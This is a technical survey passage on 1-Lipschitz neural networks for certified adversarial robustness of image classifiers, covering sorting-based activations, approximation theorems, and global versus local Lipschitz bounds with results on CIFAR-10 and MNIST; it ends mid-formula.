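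For robust accuracy at the usual radii, weight penalties complement adversarial training but don't replace it. They can replace it when the aim is a certificate, which adversarial training doesn't provide. This works only if the computed bound covers every layer and the radii are small. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median $\ell_2$ radius of just over 0.08 for a modified version of their SVHN network, whose accuracy fell to 86%. That radius covers a change of about 0.37/255 in every channel of every pixel, less than a twentieth of 8/255.

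## Why norm-constrained networks need special activations

A 1-Lipschitz network usually keeps the Lipschitz constant of every layer at or below 1. This constraint also limits which functions the network can represent, and the absolute value function is the simplest example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and two ReLU units compute it exactly:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The first weight matrix is the column $(1,-1)$ and the second is the row $(1,1)$. Each has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the layer-wise product bound is 2. Dividing both matrices by $\sqrt2$ reduces each norm to the limit of 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$ instead of $|x|$.

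The MaxMin activation sorts a pair of numbers, larger first. Given $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, it returns $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $|x|$. The two weight matrices are the column and the row with entries $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. Both have norm 1 and sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so the product bound is exactly 1.

### What a norm constraint takes from ReLU

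In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha proved that ReLU networks cannot approximate $|x|$ if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. That constraint requires the absolute values of the weights in each row of a weight matrix to add up to at most 1.

A short calculation shows why depth doesn't help. For any unit $u$ in the network, let $a=u(1)-u(0)$ and $b=u(-1)-u(0)$. The input has $a=1$ and $b=-1$, while $|x|$ has $a=b=1$. At every unit, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ all lie between $-1$ and 1. Weighted sums preserve these bounds because their absolute weights add up to at most 1. ReLU also preserves them, since it can shrink $a$ and $b$ but can't change their signs. If the signs agree, $|a+b|$ can't grow, and if they differ, $|a+b|$ is at most the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$. So $a+b$ is at most 1 for the network but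 equals 2 for $|x|$, and the network's error must be at least 1/4 at one of the points $-1$, 0 and 1. The function $|x|/2+1/4$ has exactly this error. The argument also works for tanh and sigmoid.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a related result for the spectral norm. Suppose a network has one output, no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1, and the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. As in the Jacobian formula for ReLU networks, the gradient is a product of weight matrices $W_k$ and diagonal matrices $D_k$ that hold the units' slopes. Backpropagation multiplies these factors one at a time, starting from the output. No factor can lengthen the gradient, so a final length of 1 requires every factor to preserve the length of the vector it multiplies. This property is called gradient norm preservation.

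The last weight matrix is a single row $w$ of length at most 1. The activation before it has slopes $d_i$ between 0 and 1, and multiplying by them lowers the squared length of the row by

$$\sum_i(1-d_i^2)\,w_i^2 .$$

The loss is zero only if every unit with a non-zero weight has a slope of 1. Such a unit at most adds a constant to its input, so the last two weight matrices merge into one. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, so the whole network is a linear function.

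This proof assumes that the activation acts on each unit separately and never decreases, so the result doesn't apply to activations that lack one of these properties. The absolute value decreases for negative inputs but has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at zero, and sorting mixes several units.

A network needs slope 1 almost everywhere to give the largest possible certificates. With two classes, the sign of a single score can decide the class. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value at $x$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, so it can serve as a certified radius. The signed distance to the boundary reaches this limit at every point and, as Brau and colleagues note, has slope 1 almost everywhere. A norm-constrained ReLU network with slope 1 almost everywhere is linear, so its boundary is flat and it can't give the largest possible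 certificates for a curved boundary.

The theorem rules out a slope of exactly 1, but in the Euclidean norm a deep ReLU network can come close. Rotations have a spectral norm of 1, so the constraint allows them. A ReLU on one coordinate, with biases that keep the other units on, projects every point on one side of a line onto that line. To approximate $|x|$, a network can place the input in a plane and use a series of these projections to turn the positive half of the axis through 180 degrees, onto the negative half. With $n$ projections, each turns the positive half by $180/n$ degrees and multiplies its length by the cosine of that angle. The negative half keeps a slope of size 1, and the positive half ends with a slope of about 0.61 after 10 projections and 0.95 after 100. This construction fails under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint, because most rotations have an $\ell_\infty$ norm above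 1.

The difficulty comes from constraining each layer. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) shows that if only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is limited, ReLU networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set arbitrarily closely while staying 1-Lipschitz there. The proof shrinks the target slightly, smooths it, and approximates its values and derivatives together, so the network's slope stays below 1. The individual layers may still have large norms, and then the product bound can't certify that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

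### Activations that preserve the gradient norm

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which splits a layer's units into equal-sized groups and sorts each group. At any input it only reorders the units, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every gradient. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, and FullSort sorts the entire layer at once. ReLU is a special case, since sorting the pair $(x,0)$ puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ first.

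On bounded inputs, networks with different group sizes can represent the same functions. MaxMin layers can sort a whole layer by repeatedly swapping neighbours, as bubble sort does. FullSort acts like MaxMin if the biases first shift each pair of units into a separate range of values. FullSort can be more compact, but Anil and colleagues found it harder to train.

The Householder activation reflects the input in a plane if it lies on the wrong side. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, define it for a vector $z$ and a unit vector $v$ as

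$$\sigma(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } v\cdot z>0,\\ z-2(v\cdot z)\,v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the reflection swaps the two entries of a pair whenever the second is larger, which gives MaxMin. In one dimension, with $v=1$, it gives the absolute value.

MaxMin is also an absolute value in rotated coordinates. An orthogonal matrix maps a pair of units $(x, y)$ to $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the second coordinate and applying the same matrix again gives $\frac{x+y}{2}\pm\frac{|x-y|}{2}$, the larger and the smaller of $x$ and $y$. A layer can therefore replace MaxMin with an absolute value on half of its units and leave the rest unchanged. The β-Abs activation takes the absolute value of an adjustable share β of the units and passes the others through.

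These activations fold the input space at most once per unit. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, introduced one that folds twice. For thresholds $\theta_1\le\theta_2$,

$$\mathcal N(z)=\begin{cases}z-2\theta_1 & z\le\theta_1,\\ -z & \theta_1\le z\le\theta_2,\\ z-2\theta_2 & z\ge\theta_2.\end{cases}$$

The N-activation has slope 1, then $-1$, then 1 again, and training adjusts the thresholds $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ where the slope changes. If both thresholds are zero, the function is the identity. If $\theta_2$ is zero and $\theta_1$ lies below every input that occurs, it is the absolute value. N-activation networks can therefore represent every function that MaxMin networks can on bounded inputs.

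*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, among 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each unit separately, piecewise linear ones with three pieces are the most expressive. The N-activation belongs to this family. According to Prach and Lampert, the general family is hard to train, and earlier work used three learning rates and extra loss terms.

### What GroupSort networks can approximate

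Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with groups of two can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem holds under weight constraints that guarantee the network is 1-Lipschitz. For distances in the $\ell_2$ norm, each row of the first weight matrix must have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values of each row's entries must sum to at most 1.

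The proof needs two facts about such networks. First, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between $x$ and $y$, a single linear layer can take those values at those inputs. Second, if two networks compute $f$ and $g$, other networks can compute $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$ by running the two side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping one.

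To approximate a 1-Lipschitz target $h$ within $\varepsilon$, fix a point $x$. For every other point $y$, choose a network that agrees with $h$ at both $x$ and $y$. Near $y$, this network is below $h+\varepsilon$. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the input set, and the minimum of the corresponding networks is below $h+\varepsilon$ everywhere and equal to $h$ at $x$. Taking the maximum of these minima over enough points $x$ gives a function that is also above $h-\varepsilon$ everywhere.

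Theorems for networks with one output can be applied to classifiers one class at a time. The class-distance scores that robustly classify $r$-separated classes are Lipschitz functions with one output each, so ten GroupSort networks, one per CIFAR-10 class, could approximate them. The certified radius would be $r$ minus a small approximation error. A provably robust network therefore exists for separated classes, though this argument doesn't bound its size.

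As *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) points out for a different application, running one network per score multiplies the number of hidden units by the number of outputs. The Euclidean constant of the combined output can also grow by the square root of the number of outputs, which is a factor of 3.2 for ten classes. The certificate loses only a factor of $\sqrt2$, from $M/\sqrt2$ to $M/2$, because it depends on only two scores at a time. Brau and colleagues write that it is unknown in general whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, though Anil and colleagues had settled the case in which both inputs and outputs use the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

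### The spectral-norm case

Most 1-Lipschitz networks limit the spectral norm of every layer, and the GroupSort theorem doesn't cover them. Its proof places two networks side by side, which can break the spectral norm limit. For example, two copies of the same row of length 1 satisfy the theorem's condition on the first layer, but together they form a matrix with a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The network for $|x|$ made up for this factor by using both sorted values, but a network that computes the larger of two unrelated functions cannot do the same, because it has to discard the smaller one.

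Anil and colleagues left the question open, though in their experiments they found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* calls the general question very challenging, and it still appears to be open. Brau and colleagues write that the transfer to the Euclidean setting "is not immediate". *Sandwich Slice* (2026) acknowledges that the theorems use mixed norms while its own networks use spectral normalisation.

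Exact representation on the whole line is settled, and the answer is no. Prach and Lampert studied the N-activation with thresholds $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$ as a target function. Under the conditions of the GroupSort theorem, MaxMin computes it exactly as

$$\max\big(\min(x+1,\,-x),\;x-1\big).$$

The function's three linear pieces have slopes 1, $-1$ and 1, and a column with these entries has a spectral norm of $\sqrt3$. Prach and Lampert proved that no MaxMin network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 can compute the function.

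The proof uses absolute value activations, which are equivalent. Take the first unit that folds, and let $\theta$ be its slope in $x$ before the fold. Two inputs $\delta$ apart, with the fold at their midpoint, give this unit the same value, so the fold removes a difference of $\theta\delta$ that later layers can't restore. The outputs can then differ by at most $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}\,\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. But the target changes by $\delta-2$ across any long interval around its two kinks, so its average slope approaches 1 as $\delta$ grows and eventually exceeds $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$.

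The proof needs arbitrarily long intervals, but images have a limited range. On the interval from $-3$ to 3, the average slope of the target is only 2/3, so the proof doesn't rule out a good fit there. Prach and Lampert tested this interval by training networks with three layers of 40 units for 1,000 epochs. Networks with MaxMin or absolute value activations visibly failed to match the target, while N-activation networks fit it much better. The experiment doesn't prove that MaxMin networks can't fit the target, since a deeper one might, or training may have missed a solution.

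### ReLU in residual networks

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU can recover its expressive power in a residual layer of a special form:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\tau\,W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

The usual bound for a residual block can give 3 here, but the true constant is at most 1 because the Jacobian $I-\tau W^\top DW$, where $D$ marks the units that are on, is symmetric with eigenvalues between $-1$ and 1. For example, take $b=0$ and $\tau=2$. With one input and $W=1$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$. If $W$ is a single row of length 1, the layer is a Householder activation.

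Murari and colleagues proved that networks of such layers can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, if width and depth can grow. Brau and colleagues cite this as evidence that residual connections are enough for expressiveness. But the theorem only requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, and sets no limit on the norm of the first matrix, which lifts the image into the hidden layers. Published architectures limit this matrix to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory can't show that these architectures can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

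Their second theorem constrains every layer explicitly, and a width of $d+3$ is enough for $d$ inputs, or 3,075 units for CIFAR-10. The network carries a copy of the image through all its layers, computes one linear piece at a time, and uses the three extra units to keep running minima and maxima. However, the theorem limits the norms of blocks of each matrix, so some of the linear maps can stretch a vector in the Euclidean norm. The proof also sets the trainable residual part to the identity, and its only activation sorts two units, so the result is closer to the GroupSort theorem than to the residual networks that people train.

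### How much width and depth GroupSort needs

*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) gives explicit network sizes for the GroupSort theorem, under the same conditions on the weights. Size is the number of hidden units, and depth is the number of weight matrices. Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces, and MaxMin computes the maximum of $m$ values in about $\log_2 m$ layers by comparing them in pairs.

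A network of depth $2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil+1$ and size at most $3m^2+m-1$ is enough for a 1-Lipschitz function with $m$ linear pieces on convex regions, whatever the number of inputs. With 8 pieces, the network needs at most 7 weight matrices and 199 hidden units. If the function is also convex and has one input, 4 matrices and 15 units suffice. The bounds can be far larger when the regions are not convex.

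A GroupSort network with $q$ weight matrices needs at least $\frac12(q-1)\,m^{1/(q-1)}$ units to compute a function of one input that has $m$ pieces. For 1,000 pieces and the best choice of depth, this lower bound is about 10 units, while the upper bound is 3 million. Tanielian and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is wide.

The N-activation needs a smaller network for functions of one input, although its guarantee concerns spectral norms. Prach and Lampert proved that a network of width 2 can compute any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one input with $k$ kinks, using $k+5$ linear layers and $\frac32k+5$ activations. For eight kinks, that is 13 linear layers and 17 activations. Each step sends the signal through two channels with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$, and applies the N-activation to the second. This multiplies the slope by $\alpha^2-\beta^2$,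 which can be any number from $-1$ to 1, between the activation's two thresholds and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

The guarantees deteriorate quickly with the number of inputs. To approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function on $[0,1]^d$ within $\varepsilon$, Tanielian and colleagues give a depth of order $d^2\log_2(2\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ and a size of order

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d^2}.$$

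Ignoring constant factors, the upper bound is 640,000 units for two inputs and an error of 0.1. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound has about 29 million digits. It covers the worst function of this kind, and a useful classifier may need far fewer units. An earlier bound for ReLU networks grows only like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, but it doesn't guarantee that the network is 1-Lipschitz.

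Sorting in larger groups can reduce the depth a network needs. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) proves that three layers with FullSort can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. One step of the proof uses a plane that is too steep for that norm, but replacing it with a plane that varies only along the coordinate where the two points differ most fixes the proof. Two layers seem to be too few. A two-layer network sorts its linear pieces once and then takes a weighted sum with fixed weights, and in experiments it failed to fit a simple roof shape made of three planes. A third layer lets the network discard values between two sorts.

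### Changing only the activation

Anil and colleagues compared activations by training 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate Wasserstein distances whose true values were known. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its averages on the two. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximise this difference estimates the distance from below, and a more expressive network should come closer to the true value. They chose pairs of distributions that are exactly 1 apart and for which the best function is a cone with slope 1. The table gives the estimates.

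| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout keeps only the largest value in each group, so it discards part of the signal. Extra depth helped ReLU a little, as expected if ReLU can bend a function only gradually without losing slope. MaxMin also needed depth, while FullSort networks reached the solution even when shallow.

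The weight constraint also matters. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which usually leaves the other singular values below 1, so the gradient still shrinks. Björck orthonormalisation moves them all towards 1. Its simplest form is the Parseval step with $\beta=\frac12$, a far larger value than Cisse and colleagues used. Four repetitions raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

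With both constraints, Anil and colleagues used networks with three layers of 720 units to estimate the distance between real images and the output of an image generator. The true distance isn't known, but higher estimates are better.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
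| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, MaxMin raised the estimate by 0.41 with spectral normalisation and by 0.76 with orthonormal matrices. The activation therefore helps more when the matrices also preserve the gradient.

Classifiers don't need a slope of 1 everywhere, so Anil and colleagues also tested ReLU on classification. They trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights, scaled to allow a Lipschitz constant of 10. At the training images, the GroupSort network came close to this limit, while the ReLU network reached only about 8. Tighter constraints also made ReLU units stay on more often. At worst, about 10% were on for every image and so acted linearly.

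*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* tested robustness on MNIST by constraining the weights in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and training for large margins. MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks, and they resisted PGD attacks better. The paper certifies robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ when the margin exceeds $K\varepsilon/2$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. This condition is too weak, because in the $\ell_\infty$ norm the margin has to exceed $2K\varepsilon$.

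Going beyond MaxMin has brought much smaller gains. Prach and Lampert replaced MaxMin with the N-activation in one convolutional design, using three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, certified robust accuracy rose in seven of the nine comparisons, but the changes ranged from $-0.6$ to $+0.9$ percentage points and averaged 0.2. The N-activation's initialization mattered far more. With one type of layer on CIFAR-10, networks reached 60.7% when half the activations started as absolute values and half as the identity, and 51.2% when all started as the identity.

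## Why a global bound costs more than smoothness near the data

Adversarial training makes a network smooth near the data, while a 1-Lipschitz network is smooth everywhere, and this stricter condition seems to lower accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compares 18-layer residual networks trained both ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked with AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. The adversarially trained network reached 87.0% clean and 61.9% robust accuracy, while the most robust Lipschitz-constrained network reached 76.9% and 53.0%. Both robust accuracies come from the same attack, so loose certificates can't explain the gap, though the constrained networks also used different layers.

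### Functions pay nothing

Suppose that we know a score $f$ only at the training images, and that between any two of them it changes by at most $L$ times their distance. The formula

$$F(x)=\min_u\big[f(u)+L\|x-u\|\big],$$

with $u$ running over the training images, extends the score to every possible input. At a training image, the term for that image gives the right value. No other term is smaller, because $f$ can't drop by more than $L$ times the distance between two images. Each term is $L$-Lipschitz in $x$, and so is the smallest of them. This is McShane's extension theorem, and it holds for every norm.

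Extending ten scores one at a time can raise their joint Euclidean Lipschitz constant, just as running one network per class can. If both inputs and outputs use the $\ell_2$ norm, Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees a joint extension of all ten scores that keeps the constant at $L$.

Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212 between the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes. If two classes have scores of $-1$ and 1, the Lipschitz constant on the data is therefore at most $2/0.212$, or 9.4. The extension then certifies a radius of at least 0.106 at every training image, as the class-distance scores do.

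*Pay attention to your loss* proves that, for any two closed classes, limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict the shape of the decision boundary either. In one of its experiments, a 1-Lipschitz network learned the signed distance to the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve.

Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* that a network can't reach zero training error if its global $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant is below about 4. They assume that the network should output 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and count the pairs of images that are too close together for a given constant to allow this. The closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, which does require a constant of $1/0.212$, or 4.7. But this requirement comes from the fixed targets, and scaling down the outputs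 would remove it without changing any prediction.

In principle, local constants have no advantage over a global one. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) considers a finite set of points that a two-class network certifies at radius $\varepsilon$ using local constants. Two of these points with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A second classifier can give every location in the input space the label of its nearest point in the set, with a score equal to the distance to the boundary between the labels. For any point $x$ in the set, a boundary location is at least as close to some point $y$ of the other class as to $x$, so its distance from $x$ is at least $\|x-y\|/2 > \varepsilon$. The score has slope 1, so its global constant certifies every point in the set. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find such a network and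 that the computed bound on its constant may be too loose to use.

### Two images and the gap between them

The two kinds of smoothness differ even with a single input $t$. For example, suppose one image is at $t=0$ with a score of $-1$, another is at $t=0.212$ with a score of 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.031.

A local condition covers only the intervals from 0 to 0.031 and from 0.181 to 0.212. A score that is flat on both has a local Lipschitz constant of 0 at each image, but it must climb from $-1$ to 1 over the remaining 0.150, which takes a slope of at least $2/0.150$, or 13.3. A straight ramp from one image to the other has a slope of 9.4 everywhere. The function that is smoothest near the images is therefore not the smoothest overall, and a method that measures changes only near the images does not favor the ramp.

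Nor does it have a reason to prefer a slope of 13.3 to a slope of 1,000. The score

$$s(t)=-1+1000\,\min\big(\max(t-0.105,\,0),\,0.002\big)$$

makes the whole climb between 0.105 and 0.107. It needs only one clipped ReLU unit, and its local constant at both images is 0. The decision boundary is at 0.106, as it is for the ramp, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to change either prediction. But the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.001 for this score, compared with 0.106 for the ramp. Lassance and colleagues take the example to its limit, with a score that jumps halfway between the two images. Its local constant is still 0, but it has no finite global constant.

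They also looked for this pattern in trained CIFAR-10 networks by adding random noise to 100 training images and recording the steepest change in the outputs at each distance. For an adversarially trained network, the estimated Lipschitz constant was small close to the images and rose at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of around 0.3, where noise can move an image well towards another class. For a network built to be non-expansive in the $\ell_2$ norm, the estimate barely changed with radius. Adversarial training seems to leave steep changes in the gaps between classes. However, the estimates are too low because random noise seldom points in the steepest direction, and the two networks also had different architectures.

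A network that has to be right only near the data can make up for a weak signal by using larger weights, as long as the score is steep only outside the neighbourhoods of the images. Under a global bound, the score has to rise by at least $L\varepsilon$ between the boundary and each image, and its slope can't exceed $L$ anywhere. Any layer that shrinks the gradient reduces the slope available to achieve that rise.

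For the two images, a radius of 0.031 takes up only 29% of the ramp's 0.106. The $\ell_2$ norm leaves even more room, since the closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are about 13 times as far apart as a common certified radius requires. The distance between training images therefore can't explain why a global bound requires more of a network than smoothness near the data. The remaining possible explanations are the shape the function must have around many images at once and the difficulty of predicting images the network hasn't seen.

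### Corners need extra pieces

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traces part of the cost to the shape of the functions that networks compute. With a free choice of function, a global certificate can be exact for any decision boundary. The signed distance achieves this for two classes. For any number of classes, let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and give the predicted class the score $d(x)$ and every other class a score of 0. The difference between any two scores is then 1-Lipschitz. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same prediction, this follows from the triangle inequality. If their predictions differ, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point $a$, and

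$$d(x)+d(x')\;\le\;\|x-a\|+\|a-x'\|\;=\;\|x-x'\| .$$

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant of the score difference gives a certified radius of exactly $d(x)$ at every input. This construction keeps the boundary and covers the whole space, whereas the 2021 construction could move the boundary and covered only a finite set of points.

Networks with ReLU or MaxMin activations are piecewise linear, so in general they can't compute the exact distance to the decision boundary. The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so the inputs whose certified radius is exactly $\varepsilon$ form flat pieces. Where the boundary has a corner, the inputs at a true distance of $\varepsilon$ form a circular arc around it, which flat pieces can approximate but not match.

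In Leino's example, one class occupies the lower-left quarter of the plane and the other class occupies the rest. The score $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is zero on the boundary between them. A MaxMin network computes this score with two hidden units, and the layer-wise product bound on its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so a loose bound does not weaken the certificate. The input $(0.4,\,0.4)$ is 0.57 from the closest point of the boundary, which is the corner, but its certified radius is only 0.4. For an attack radius of 0.5, that input is safe but has no certificate. The same is true of 21% of the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 0.5.

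Adding linear pieces to the score rounds off the corner. The new score is the largest of several linear functions $x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta$, with angles $\theta$ spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. The boundary stays where it was, and every piece has slope 1. With two angles, which gives the original score, the certified radius in the worst direction is 71% of the true distance. With three angles it is 92%, and with ten it is 99.6%.

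Leino then trained MaxMin networks with one hidden layer on points that curve around such a corner, at least 0.5 from the ideal boundary. Two hidden units are enough to draw that boundary. A network with 20 units certified more points than one with two but still left some uncertified, and a network with 200 certified nearly all of them. The experiment tested only these three widths, so the number needed to certify nearly all the points lies between 20 and 200. Ten linear pieces come within half a percent of the true distance, so some of the hundredfold increase in width is probably due to the training or the single hidden layer.

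Higher dimensions make the problem much worse. Suppose that $d$ flat boundaries meet at right angles, and consider the cube of side $\varepsilon$ beyond the corner. A score whose level curves run parallel to the boundaries certifies nothing inside the cube, but only the part within $\varepsilon$ of the corner is really at risk. That part takes up a fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

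of the cube, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial function to fractions. The fraction is 79% for two dimensions, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. In ten dimensions, almost every input in the cube is therefore robust but uncertified, and the farthest is more than three times as far from the boundary as it needs to be. The calculation assumes inputs spread evenly through the cube. Leino doesn't measure how often photographs fall into such corners, or how sharp the corners are in trained image classifiers.

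The small networks had too few units, which mostly caused them to underfit. They made the corner blunter than 90 degrees, which brings the certificate closer to the true distance but makes the boundary less accurate. The lower clean accuracy of certified networks would fit this pattern. Adding units creates another problem, because training encourages the network to round off corners only near training images. A test image near any other corner may lack a certificate even if the network classifies it correctly and robustly.

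Leino suggests using smooth activations that preserve the gradient norm to avoid this problem. Randomised smoothing, which predicts the most common class over many noisy copies of an input, already produces curved boundaries, and Leino thinks this may help explain the method's higher certified accuracy. But its guarantees hold only with high probability, and it needs many passes through the network for each image.

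Replacing the global constant with the exact local one doesn't solve the problem. If the local constant is the same everywhere, it equals the global one and the radii don't change. Otherwise it jumps somewhere along the curve of inputs at distance $\varepsilon$, since a piecewise linear function has only finitely many slopes. Two inputs on either side of the jump have almost the same margin but clearly different constants, so at least one of them gets a radius smaller than $\varepsilon$.

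### Certifying with local bounds

Even so, local bounds help in practice because they ignore steep units whose output can't change near the image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, compute for each image the range that every unit's input can take under the permitted perturbations. If a ReLU's input stays below zero throughout that range, its output is constant, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices. Deleting rows or columns can't raise a spectral norm, so the result never exceeds the global product bound.

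An ordinary ReLU is constant only when it is off. Written with ordinary ReLUs, the steep score from the two-image example is

$$s(t)=-1+1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.105)-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.107).$$

Near $t=0$ both units are off, so the local bound is 0. Near $t=0.212$ both are on, and the bound is 2,000 even though their slopes cancel. A single unit with capped output is constant near both images, so its bound is 0 at each. Huang and colleagues therefore clip every activation at a learned threshold and add a loss term that pushes units towards their constant ranges. Their method removed more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

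The experiments used CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, certified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. The table compares them with networks trained and certified with global bounds, using two different losses. The first, from Leino and colleagues, adds a "not certified" class whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach within the radius. The second combines the global constant with the range of each unit.

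| Activation and loss | Global: clean (%) | Global: certified (%) | Local: clean (%) | Local: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, extra class | 70.7 | 49.3 | 76.4 | 51.3 |
| ReLU, unit ranges | 65.7 | 51.3 | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| MaxMin | 77.0 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 60.7 |

With ReLU, the local bound raised clean accuracy by at least five points and certified accuracy by two or three. With MaxMin, it hardly changed clean accuracy, though that comparison also mixes two losses, using the extra class for the global bound and the unit ranges for the local one. Switching from ReLU to MaxMin under a global bound raised certified accuracy by nine points. Much of the accuracy that a ReLU network loses under a global bound therefore seems to be due to the activation, which shrinks the gradient.

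A network benefits little from the local bound unless it is trained with it. Applying the bound to a finished network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Huang and colleagues also found that networks trained with the local bound had more units that could vary under perturbation than the network trained with a global bound, yet their local bounds were tighter. Training apparently switched off the units that contributed most to the Lipschitz constant and left the others free to improve accuracy.

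The local bound must be computed separately for every image. In one layer, power iteration took an average of 137 steps to converge. Huang and colleagues save work by skipping the 51.0% of test images that the global bound already certifies and the 35.2% that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after a 100-step PGD attack. Only the remaining 13.8% need the local bound, which certifies about a quarter of them. A deployed system would save less, since the attack takes 100 forward and backward passes. Training also needs extra memory to store a starting vector for every image at every layer. Certified accuracy fell to 0.5% with random starting vectors and two steps of power iteration, and ten steps raised it only to 51.6%.

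A global bound, by contrast, only has to be computed once. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, took less than 0.1 seconds per 1024-by-1024 image to certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing. Because the bound is computed only once, the calculation can also be slow and careful. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness. After training, the program computes and stores a sound bound for each pair of classes. The faster estimate that Leino and colleagues use during training has no such guarantee.

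### How much of the cost comes from the loss

Some of the apparent cost of a global bound comes from training 1-Lipschitz networks with a loss meant for unconstrained ones. With two classes and a single score $f$, cross-entropy is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big),$$

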